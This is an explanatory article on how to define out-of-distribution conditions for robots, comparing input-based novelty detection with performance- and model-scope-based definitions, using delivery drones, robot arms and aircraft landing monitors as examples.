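# Defining out-of-distribution for robots by task failure

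## What a distribution shift is for a robot that acts

In machine learning, a model is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it operates outside the conditions its engineers trained it for. Models tend to be less reliable in such conditions. A photo-tagging program might then assign a wrong tag, but a robot moves according to its model's output and can hit something.

Roboticists disagree about what "out-of-distribution" (OOD) should mean. On the usual, input-based definition, a robot is OOD when its inputs are unlike its training data. Others prefer a performance-based definition, on which a robot is OOD when new conditions make it do its task worse. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observed in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition and that authors often leave their own implicit. Their example of a robot is a drone that delivers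 packages in a city.

### The drone, its policy and its cost

Many times a second, the drone's cameras and other sensors produce an observation, and a policy, which is a learned function, turns it into an action, such as a change in propeller speed. The drone in Sinha and colleagues' example has separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control, but for most purposes here they can be treated as one policy. Each action moves the drone, which changes the next observation and so affects the next action, forming a closed loop. If a gust pushes the drone a metre to the left, the next image shows the offset and the policy can steer back. The loop can also feed an error into the next step and make it larger.

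A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, here a single delivery flight, and it is scored by a cost between 0 for success and 1 for failure. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines the cost for a given policy in a given environment, where "environment" covers everything external to the robot, such as the obstacles, the wind, or the object a gripper has to lift. The paper assumes that the robot can measure the cost only once the rollout is over. The expected cost is the average over all the environments that occur in a place, and if every flight scores either 0 or 1, it is the failure rate.

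Somebody has to choose the cost, and the right one is not always obvious. In November 2025 an Amazon drone in Waco, Texas, delivered its package, clipped an internet cable as it took off again, and made what the company calls a safe contingent landing, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. That flight scores 0 if the cost covers only the package, but not if it also covers the propellers and the customer's internet connection.

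This vocabulary applies to robot arms as well as drones. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that maps a camera image and a written instruction to a robot arm's movements. Each action has three numbers for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The simulator moves the arm and returns a new image after each action, up to a limit of 220 actions. A rollout is labeled 0 if the simulator reports success within that limit and 1 otherwise.

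### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those the robot meets in use. Statisticians define it using pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct output. A shift occurs when the training pairs and the new pairs come from different joint distributions p(x, y). A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

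In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct labels for objects such as trees are the same in the dark, but the model has not trained on such images and may get them wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

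In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. Suppose the drone's pedestrian detector moves to a country where more people walk. Pedestrians look the same as before, but the best guess about an ambiguous image changes. For example, a certain blurry shape might appear in 20% of frames that contain a pedestrian and in 5% of frames that do not. If one frame in ten contains a pedestrian, a frame with the shape contains one about 31% of the time. If four frames in ten do, this rises to about 73%. A detector that correctly learned to ignore the shape in the old country would therefore be wrong to ignore it in the new one.

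In a concept shift, the relation between x and y changes. For example, as the drone's motors wear out, the same command produces less thrust, and a learned model of how the drone moves becomes dangerously inaccurate. The commands and camera images may still look ordinary, which is one reason Sinha and colleagues caution that methods for spotting unusual inputs generally work only for covariate shift.

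Real conditions do not always fit a single kind of shift. Amazon reported that dust in the air around Phoenix, Arizona, can sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor on its drones. If x is the sensor reading and y is the true height, dust changes which heights are likely for a given reading. This is concept shift. If the dust also makes the camera images hazy, that is covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out a common taxonomy with a residual class for shifts that fit none of the named kinds.

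None of these definitions depends on how well the drone does its job. Farid and colleagues describe a hypothetical drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. New lighting is a covariate shift for this drone but has no effect on the cost, while a denser set of obstacles may raise the cost a lot.

### An input, a rollout or a site

People apply the word OOD to at least three different things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them.

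"Out-of-distribution" can describe a single input. An anomaly detector on a flying robot, for example, scores how far one camera frame lies from the training frames, without using the rest of the flight.

"Out-of-distribution" can describe a whole rollout, though the part of the rollout used to decide this can vary. Zhu and colleagues classify each rollout from its opening image and instruction alone, so their classifier cannot detect a change that begins halfway through. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead adds up an unfamiliarity score over a sliding window, because recent policies often cope with brief or mild unfamiliarity.

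Out-of-distribution (OOD) can also describe a site, meaning the distribution of environments that a place produces. Farid and colleagues use the word this way. They test whether a set of new environments comes from a distribution on which the policy has a higher expected cost. The test takes several trials, though a handful was enough in their experiments. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the corresponding point about image classifiers. If OOD means that accuracy has fallen below some threshold, only a set of images can be OOD, not a single image.

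The performance-based and input-based definitions can give different results. Suppose that 5% of the training flights took place in fog, and that the drone fails on 1% of clear flights and 10% of foggy ones. Its expected failure rate in training is about 1.5%. If the drone is then sent to a coastal town where 60% of flights are foggy, the rate rises to 6.4%, more than four times as high. Yet every frame from the new town resembles something in the training data, so a detector that examines frames one at a time has little to flag. The town is therefore OOD under the performance-based definition, even though none of its frames is OOD under the input-based one. The reverse also happens, as when glare off a greenhouse produces a frame that may be unlike anything in training, on an otherwise routine flight in a routine town.

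The meaning of an error rate depends on what the detector classifies. A false positive is an alarm on an ordinary frame for a frame-by-frame detector, but for Farid and colleagues it means wrongly classifying a whole set of environments as OOD.

### Why the drone's inputs are not independent samples

Standard machine learning theory assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A robot's inputs break this assumption even when nothing unusual has happened.

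One cause is that conditions persist. Engineers typically build a training set by shuffling together images from many trips in all sorts of weather, whereas a vehicle on one trip probably gets the same kind of weather from start to finish. As Sinha and colleagues point out, each trip therefore looks like a distribution shift relative to the training set. Persistent conditions also make errors come in runs. An object detector that misses 2% of trees, scattered at random across frames, may do little harm, since it will probably catch the tree in the next frame. A detector with the same average that misses every tree on foggy evenings is much more dangerous.

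Separate flights can be linked in the same way. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other, FLYING reported. Counting these collisions as two independent draws from the drone's failure rate would be a mistake, because one obstacle accounts for both.

The other cause is that the policy's actions determine its later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, and a trip lasts T steps. If the inputs were independent, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But a single mistake can take the robot to a state the expert never visited, where the policy has no relevant training and may keep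 making mistakes until the trip ends. This can begin at any of the T steps, with probability roughly ε at each, and can cause up to T mistakes, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 0.001 and a trip of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also showed that the growth can be linear in T if engineers let the learner's policy control the robot during data collection, record what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retrain on all the data. The result is strongest where the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. An expert can usually do this with a drone in open sky, but perhaps not with one flying between two power lines.

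A drone can also cause a distribution shift by changing how it flies. In another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, engineers collect data with a slow, cautious policy to learn how other aircraft and people behave around the drone. If the drone then flies aggressively, the aircraft and people react differently and the learned predictions become unreliable, even though the environment is otherwise the same.

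### Familiar or not, success or failure

Two questions about any flight are now separable: whether its inputs resemble the training data, and whether it succeeds. Crossing them gives four cases.

| | Flight succeeds | Flight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | A sunny delivery to a lawn like hundreds in the training data | The same sort of lawn in the same light, but the policy misjudges a thin cable and clips it on take-off |
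| Unfamiliar inputs | The first delivery over snow; the package lands where it should | Smoke from a wildfire, absent from the training data; the drone flies into a tree |

Amazon's dust problem arguably belongs in the lower-left cell. The company paused deliveries to correct it but said that it "never experienced an actual safety issue", according to Silicon UK's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries In US*. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 751 of 1,400 rollouts (54%) succeeded under deliberately shifted conditions. That proportion depends on the seven kinds of change they chose and how severe they made them, so it doesn't carry over to other robots, but it shows that a robot can often succeed despite unfamiliar inputs.

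A real failure can be hard to place in the right row. Two Amazon drones crashed during testing in Oregon in December 2024 after incorrect altitude indications. Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with their sensors, but FLYING notes that the National Transportation Safety Board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, so rain seems not to have been the cause. Amazon was testing a software upgrade at the time.

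The definitions divide this table differently. The input-based definition separates the top row from the bottom row. Guérin and colleagues' alternative, out-of-model-scope, describes an input on which a particular model gives a wrong output. It separates the columns, but for single predictions rather than whole flights. The performance-based definition ignores the rows and depends on whether the share of flights in the right-hand column is larger in the new conditions than in training. This is close to the system-level view of Sinha and colleagues, who focus on the competence of the whole robot.

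### False alarms, missed failures and AUROC

A monitor that runs alongside the policy usually outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is a warning on a rollout that would have succeeded, and a missed failure is a rollout that fails without a warning. According to Guérin and colleagues, false alarms make a system less available and missed failures make it less safe.

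Suppose that a novelty detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is, gives these scores to eight flights.

| Flight | Inputs | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | success | 0.10 |
| B | familiar | success | 0.20 |
| C | familiar | success | 0.30 |
| D | familiar | failure | 0.35 |
| E | unfamiliar | success | 0.40 |
| F | unfamiliar | failure | 0.60 |
| G | unfamiliar | success | 0.70 |
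| H | unfamiliar | failure | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm sounds on flights F, G and H. It misses D, one of the three failed flights, and gives a false alarm on G, one of the five successful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 catches every failure but adds a false alarm on E. Raising it to 0.8 removes the false alarms but misses D and F.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the positive cases are the three failures and the negative cases are the five successes, which gives 15 pairs. Failure H scores above all five successes, F above four and D above three, so the failure scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs and the AUROC is 0.8.

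If the unfamiliar flights are the positive cases instead, the same scores give an AUROC of 1, because E, F, G and H all score above A, B, C and D. The detector therefore identifies unfamiliar flights perfectly but predicts failure only moderately well on these eight flights. A reported AUROC means little unless the reader knows which cases counted as positive.

Zhu and colleagues test a detector of shifted inputs and a separate failure predictor that also uses the robot's actions. The shift detector has an AUROC of 0.945, and at its fixed threshold it flags 85% of shifted inputs and 6% of unshifted ones. The failure predictor reaches an AUROC of 0.850 after 60 actions. The two scores measure performance on different tasks, so the gap between them does not make the failure predictor the worse tool. Even a perfect shift detector, used as a failure alarm on those 1,400 shifted rollouts, would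 sound every time, and 751 of the alarms would be false.

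## The view that OOD means unlike the training data

Engineers fit a policy to a finite set of examples, and they only have evidence that it works on inputs like those examples. People who hold the input-based definition conclude that an input unlike the training data should trigger a warning, even if nobody can say what will go wrong. On this view, the drone's first delivery over snow was OOD even though the package landed where it should, because nobody had grounds before the flight to expect that it would.

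### Membership of the training distribution

Guérin and colleagues, who criticise this definition, state it formally. The in-distribution set contains every input that comes from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect monitor outputs 0 for inputs in this set and 1 for all others. The definition doesn't depend on the policy, so two drones with the same training data and different policies would have the same perfect monitor.

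A widely used survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), says that what counts as "the distribution" depends on the application. It reports that most work looks for semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class absent from training, such as a frog shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. That emphasis suits image classifiers better than robots. A drone's pedestrian detector has classes, but a policy that outputs propeller speeds does not. Much of what is new to that policy, such as fog or snow, is covariate shift.

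Engineers have only samples from the distribution, so in practice they use a statistical test to judge whether a new input belongs to it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a new sample comes from the same distribution as a reference set. Suppose the drone's engineers set aside 99 ordinary frames, score each for unfamiliarity, and then score a new frame. If two of the 99 score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (2 + 1)/100, or 0.03. An alarm set to sound when the p-value is 0.05 or less will go off on at most 5% of new ordinary frames.

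This procedure is conformal calibration. Its 5% false alarm rate holds for any score, however crude, as long as the new frame and the reference frames are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive frames from one flight are not exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the ability to catch outliers depends entirely on the score. A score picked at random would still have a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch only about 5% of the strange frames.

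### Novelty scores

**Softmax confidence.** A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "tree", "roof" and "person" become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The softmax confidence score is the largest probability, and a low score counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The score takes very little computation, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it remains competitive with much more elaborate methods. But a policy that outputs continuous motor commands has no class probabilities, so the score is mostly useful for a robot's perception component.

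Feature-distance scores compare a new image with the training data using the image's features, the list of numbers produced by the layer before the logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features are from the average for the nearest class, after scaling by how much the features normally vary. For features e, class average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is (e − μ)Σ⁻¹(e − μ)ᵀ. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a new image differs from the class average by 5 on both. The first feature adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds 0.25. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training example instead, so it doesn't assume that each class has a particular shape.

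A density estimator models the training distribution directly and gives unfamiliar inputs a low probability density. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. If it has trained only on ordinary images, it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly, so the error serves as the score. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes setting the threshold either as a function of the largest error on any training image or as a multiple of the standard deviation of the average error. The largest error is unreliable if the training set contains even one corrupted image.

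**Random network distillation** trains one network to match the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the training data. The mismatch between their outputs is the score, and it tends to be larger on inputs unlike the training data. *InFeR* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, classes the method as a one-class discriminator because it produces a score without modelling the training distribution.

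### The case for using novelty on a robot

None of these scores requires examples of failure, which is a serious advantage when a failure means a crashed drone, and it matters for robot arms too. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier method whose failure classifier required about 2,000 trajectories, or roughly two hours of robot time. The paper also shows a single policy failing in many ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. The nut sometimes slipped out of the gripper, early or late, and sometimes ended up tilted on the peg. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others.

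Another advantage of novelty scores is that the drone can score a frame before its policy has chosen an action, and switch to a fallback if the score is too high. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that works this way. In familiar types of environment, it used a deep neural network and drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In novel environments it went back to the baseline, so a false alarm only slowed it down, and it could safely collect training data in new places.

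A novelty score also doesn't require a cost function. An engineer can compute how unusual the internet cable in Waco looked without deciding whether clipping it counts as a failure. This might save a lot of work on a household robot with hundreds of loosely specified tasks.

The argument from unlisted hazards is probably the most important one for safety. Engineers can train detectors for birds and cranes, but not for a hazard that nobody thought of. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* argues that, if the training data is diverse enough, every anomaly is a novelty, although not every novelty is an anomaly. Looking for novelty is therefore the more general and safer approach. *Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control* (2019) reports a driving system that detected novel obstacles in its path early, without image classification or object detection.

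The argument assumes that the hazard changes the inputs and that the training data contains nothing that looks like the hazard. Worn motors may not change the inputs, at least not the camera images. A thin cable above a familiar lawn may well break the second assumption, because the lawn fills nearly all of the frame and the drone has flown over hundreds of similar lawns.

### FAIL-Detect

The most developed application to robot arms is FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' system for policies that learn by copying demonstrations. Since the demonstrations succeed, they treat a failing rollout as OOD, so failure detection becomes OOD detection over time.

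At each step, FAIL-Detect reduces the robot's recent observations, and in some versions its planned actions, to a single score. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including logpZO, which they introduced. It uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which should be typical of that noise for an ordinary observation and larger for an anomalous one. The comparison also included random network distillation and PCA-kmeans, a feature-distance method that compresses the training observations, groups them into 64 clusters and measures a new observation's distance to the nearest cluster centre.

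The alarm threshold varies over the rollout. A successful rollout's score can rise and fall as the arm reaches, grips and folds, so a constant threshold high enough to clear the peaks may be too lax the rest of the time. Xu and colleagues split a set of successful rollouts into two groups and average one group's scores at each time step to get a curve. For each rollout in the other group, they measure the deviation from this curve at each step and keep the largest. In most of the experiments, they first scale each deviation by how much scores normally vary at that step. The 95th percentile of the largest deviations sets the distance between the curve and the threshold.

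If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts, its score has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold from start to finish. The guarantee applies to whole rollouts, so it doesn't matter that successive frames resemble each other. But it only limits false alarms. If 850 of 1,000 new rollouts succeed, there will be at most about 42 false alarms on average, but any number of the 150 failures could go without a warning, so even a detector that never sounded an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

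The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets that might have been collected, so an unlucky set can give a worse rate. Bates and colleagues developed a stricter method whose guarantee applies to the particular calibration set that was collected.

Small calibration sets are a further problem. A conformal threshold can be no higher than the largest calibration score, and a new run exceeds the largest of n scores with probability up to 1/(n + 1). Limiting that probability to 5% therefore takes at least 19 runs. Xu and colleagues set the width of the band using more than 500 runs per task in simulation for one type of policy and between 70 and 90 for the other. On the real robots they used between 12 and 23 runs, and with 12 the probability can be as high as about 8%.

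The simulated experiments covered four tasks, each under normal conditions and with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through the rollout. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. Using the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and about 74% on real robots. A detector at 76% might catch 62% of failures and leave 90% of successes unflagged. An engineer would not know in advance which score would do best, so these averages somewhat overstate how well any single score would do.

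Of the individual scores, logpZO was the most consistent. It was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and came first in nine or ten (the paper gives both figures). On real robots it was among the top three in 9 of 12 and first in seven. It took about 0.04 seconds per step. STAC, an earlier method that generates 256 action predictions at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous batch, took 1.45 seconds and usually raised its alarm only after a successful rollout would have finished.

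Xu and colleagues also gave STAC a time-varying threshold, which separates the effect of the threshold from that of the score. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task under normal conditions, it took 119 steps instead of 352. Accuracy, weighted by the proportions of successes and failures, improved in five settings and fell in three.

Tests on real robots showed the weakness of the guarantee. In one test, the robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training on white and gray ones. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of the methods did worse, and at times they flagged nearly every rollout as a failure, though the policies still succeeded more than half the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow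 or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. They may be right, but this changes the definition of failure after seeing the results, and one attraction of novelty scores was that they didn't need such a definition.

Their other remedy is to recalibrate on successful rollouts from the new conditions. This reduces false alarms, but someone must first run the robot in those conditions and pick out the successes. A drone encountering wildfire smoke for the first time has no such runs.

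### The boundary problem in high dimensions

A natural way to define "inside the training data" is by the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every training example. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, enclosing a new one takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

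In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a shape lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds about 3% of its volume in three dimensions, 63% in 100 dimensions and over 99% in 500. So nearly every new point lies near the edge, beyond the flat faces that connect the training points.

By this criterion, an ordinary test image is as much OOD as an image of wildfire smoke. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution, so anyone who builds a set of OOD test images has to make subjective choices. They illustrate this by brightening photographs in steps. The images get harder to recognise, but they don't obviously become OOD at any step.

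Defenders of this view can fairly reply that the statistical definition does not depend on a convex hull, so an image from the training distribution is in-distribution wherever it falls. The geometric result does rule out finding the boundary from the training examples alone. Distance from the hull can still be informative when hull membership is not. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compared real test images with images whose pixels had been randomly shuffled. Both lay outside the hulls of their training sets, but the real images lay much closer.

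Another reply is that a learned feature space supplies the boundary. A network trained for a task should discard details irrelevant to it, so distances between features should be more meaningful than distances between pixels. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* applies random network distillation to the policy's observation embedding, the compressed description on which its actions depend. It then uses a few successful rollouts to set how much prediction error counts as normal.

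Measuring in feature space does not bring new examples back inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues took features from a pretrained image network and kept a random subset of the 512 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images, but only 26% did with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space. So feature space gives a more useful distance, but the engineer still has to choose the cut-off. Conformal calibration makes that choice explicit by fixing the share of ordinary inputs that will fall outside, but someone must still pick the share and decide which inputs are ordinary.

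Large pretrained models make the second decision harder. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD becomes ill-defined for vision-language models, which handle images and open-ended text, because there is no fixed list of classes. Most developers of these models also keep the training data private. An engineer who builds a vision-language-action model on top of one may have a complete record of the robot's demonstrations but almost none of the images from which the underlying model learned what a towel looks like.

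### Whether the scores measure what their users want

Li and colleagues agree that the question is whether an input comes from a different distribution, but argue that the usual scores measure other things. Softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known label to assign. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have several defensible labels. Models are uncertain about these photographs even though they come from the training distribution, and when Li and colleagues tried to separate them from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Scores of this kind also accepted over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

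Feature distance fails when training doesn't require the network to learn the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Larger models reduce the problem slowly. In a test with new classes similar to the old ones, even a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error that no feature-based score could remove.

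An input with low density under the training distribution isn't necessarily likely to have come from another distribution, even though density seems the most principled OOD score. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of 0, gives higher OOD scores to larger values and has an AUROC of about 0.92.

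These experiments used image and text models, not robot policies. FAIL-Detect's best score doesn't depend on a classifier, so the criticism of softmax confidence doesn't apply to it. The criticism of features is more relevant, since FAIL-Detect's image features come from an encoder trained together with the policy. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A score like that could fail to detect an unfamiliar object on the table.

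The results also weaken the argument from unlisted hazards. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from a given OOD set, Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier had a similar limit. Their network, trained on keyboards and porcupines with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, recognised bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. An engineer could choose features and examples to suit expected hazards, but not unlisted ones, which are by definition unexpected.

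## The view that OOD means the model is wrong

An engineer who fits a novelty detector to a drone usually wants to stop the drone from acting on bad predictions, and uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for them. Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should instead judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. On this view, the monitor should raise an alarm over a familiar lawn if the drone's perception model misses a thin cable above it, but not over a snowy lawn that the model labels correctly.

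### Model scope

Let f be a trained model and Ω(x) the correct answer for an input x. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of f as the set of inputs on which f is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The perfect monitor for f outputs 0 for every input in D_f and 1 for every other input. An input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope.

This perfect monitor depends on the model, unlike its input-based counterpart, so two drones with the same training data have the same perfect monitor only if their models make exactly the same mistakes. Suppose the operator replaces the drone's pedestrian detector with a larger one that recognises people under umbrellas, which the old one missed. Alarms on these people used to be correct but are now false. The new detector may also fail on images that the old one got right, so the monitor needs to be tested again after every model update, even if the training data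 stays the same.

The definition removes some of the ambiguity in the word OOD. On the brightened photographs that Guérin and colleagues used to illustrate this ambiguity, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as the brightness factor rose to 2, 3 and 4. Anyone with the correct labels can count the photographs that the classifier gets wrong, without deciding which of them are OOD. The same methods, such as softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance, can serve as monitors under both definitions, and only the test of success differs.

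The equation f(x) = Ω(x) suits classifiers better than robots. A model that outputs numbers is almost never exactly right, so someone has to choose how much error to tolerate. A policy may also have no single correct action to compare with, since a drone can pass a tree on the left or on the right. Guérin and colleagues write that their approach could easily extend to other tasks. That seems right for a perception model but is doubtful for a policy that maps images straight to motor commands.

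### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how good a proxy unfamiliarity is for model error. Their familiar data came from three collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained blurred, pixelated or brightened versions of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. All of the models were image classifiers, so the numbers don't apply directly to robots.

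Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do without building one because they knew which dataset each image came from. It rejected every OOD image and accepted every familiar one, and they counted how many of the network's errors it had rejected. In the median case with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on the altered images and on the attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

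A perfect OOD detector misses the errors that the network makes on familiar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that uses the same kinds of network, reports accuracies of 92% or 93% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. Suppose a test mixes 10,000 familiar images with 10,000 images of new classes, and the network is right on 93% of the familiar ones. It gets 700 familiar images wrong and all 10,000 of the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or about 93%. At 73% accuracy, it catches about 79%.

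A test with equal numbers of familiar and new-class images overstates the share of errors an OOD detector would catch when new classes are rare. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, a test of 20,000 images contains 200 new-class images, all of which the model gets wrong. At 93% accuracy on familiar images, the model also makes 1,386 errors on those. A perfect OOD detector catches only the 200 new-class errors, about 13% of the total. A delivery drone on an established route probably sees new classes at a rate closer to one in a hundred than to one in two.

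The choice of definition also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs across the 54 cases. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of feature values that the network produces on training images and rejects anything outside it. It was clearly the most cautious of the six when the target was the network's errors, but not when the target was OOD images. The benefits of ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values before computing a score, were also clearer when errors were the target. An engineer who picked a monitor from a table of OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one.

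The model-scope view also suggests that, when fitting a monitor, one should leave out the training images that the model misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. The input-based definition counts these as normal data, but a monitor of errors should reject them. Leaving such images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss in precision.

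Engineers can compute model scope exactly on a labelled test set, but a drone in flight has no labels, so its monitor still needs a score and a threshold. Dang and colleagues compared ways of choosing the threshold across 216 combinations of dataset, network, monitor and threat, where a threat is a change such as blur or a new class. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat that came later. When that threat was not known in advance, tuning on familiar data alone worked better than adding a pool of other threats. Engineers who could collect examples of the coming threat would probably have added them to the training data already, so the problem of unlisted hazards remains under the new definition.

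### Functional uncertainty

Sinha and colleagues describe a related idea, functional uncertainty, which concerns a particular model's domain of competence, meaning when and where engineers can trust its individual predictions. Model scope depends on whether a prediction is correct, whereas functional uncertainty depends on whether anyone has good grounds to trust it. If the drone's detector correctly labels a smoky shape as a tree, but only by luck, the image is within the model's scope and the functional uncertainty is still high.

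Functional uncertainty can come from an unfamiliar input or from a rare input within the training distribution, so it can be high even when conditions haven't changed since training. If 5% of the drone's training flights took place in fog, a foggy frame is in-distribution, but the model may have had too few foggy examples to learn from.

Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to be wrong from a novelty score or the model's own confidence output. They can also train several copies of the model from different random starting points and measure how much the copies disagree. All of these estimates can go wrong when conditions shift. Sinha and colleagues note that confidence measures are generally hard to keep calibrated under such shifts, and classifiers are often confidently wrong on OOD data. For example, a detector that is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence on clear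 days might be right only half the time at that confidence in smoke.

Functional uncertainty also depends on what the model is for, because judging competence requires a measure of performance. That measure can be generic, such as the gap between predicted and true probabilities, or specific to the job, such as how well the drone lands. A job-specific measure makes functional uncertainty partly about the robot, not just the model.

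### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Aviation engineers have tried to use these definitions together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a model that finds the runway in a camera image during landing.

One monitor checks the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For landing, these include limits on distance, approach angle and the aircraft's tilt. The monitor compares readings from other sensors with these limits and needs no machine learning. Dario and colleagues used a dataset with 12,212 training images but discarded all except the 7,868 that fell inside the declared limits.

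Another monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The remaining monitor covers model scope. It rejects an image when values from the last layer of the runway detector fall outside the ranges that occurred with correct detections.

Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD for monitors that use only inputs. They classify any monitor that uses a model's internal features or outputs as a model-scope monitor, since an odd feature could come from an odd image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly. By that rule, many novelty scores in the robotics literature are model-scope monitors, including those that measure distance in a policy's feature space.

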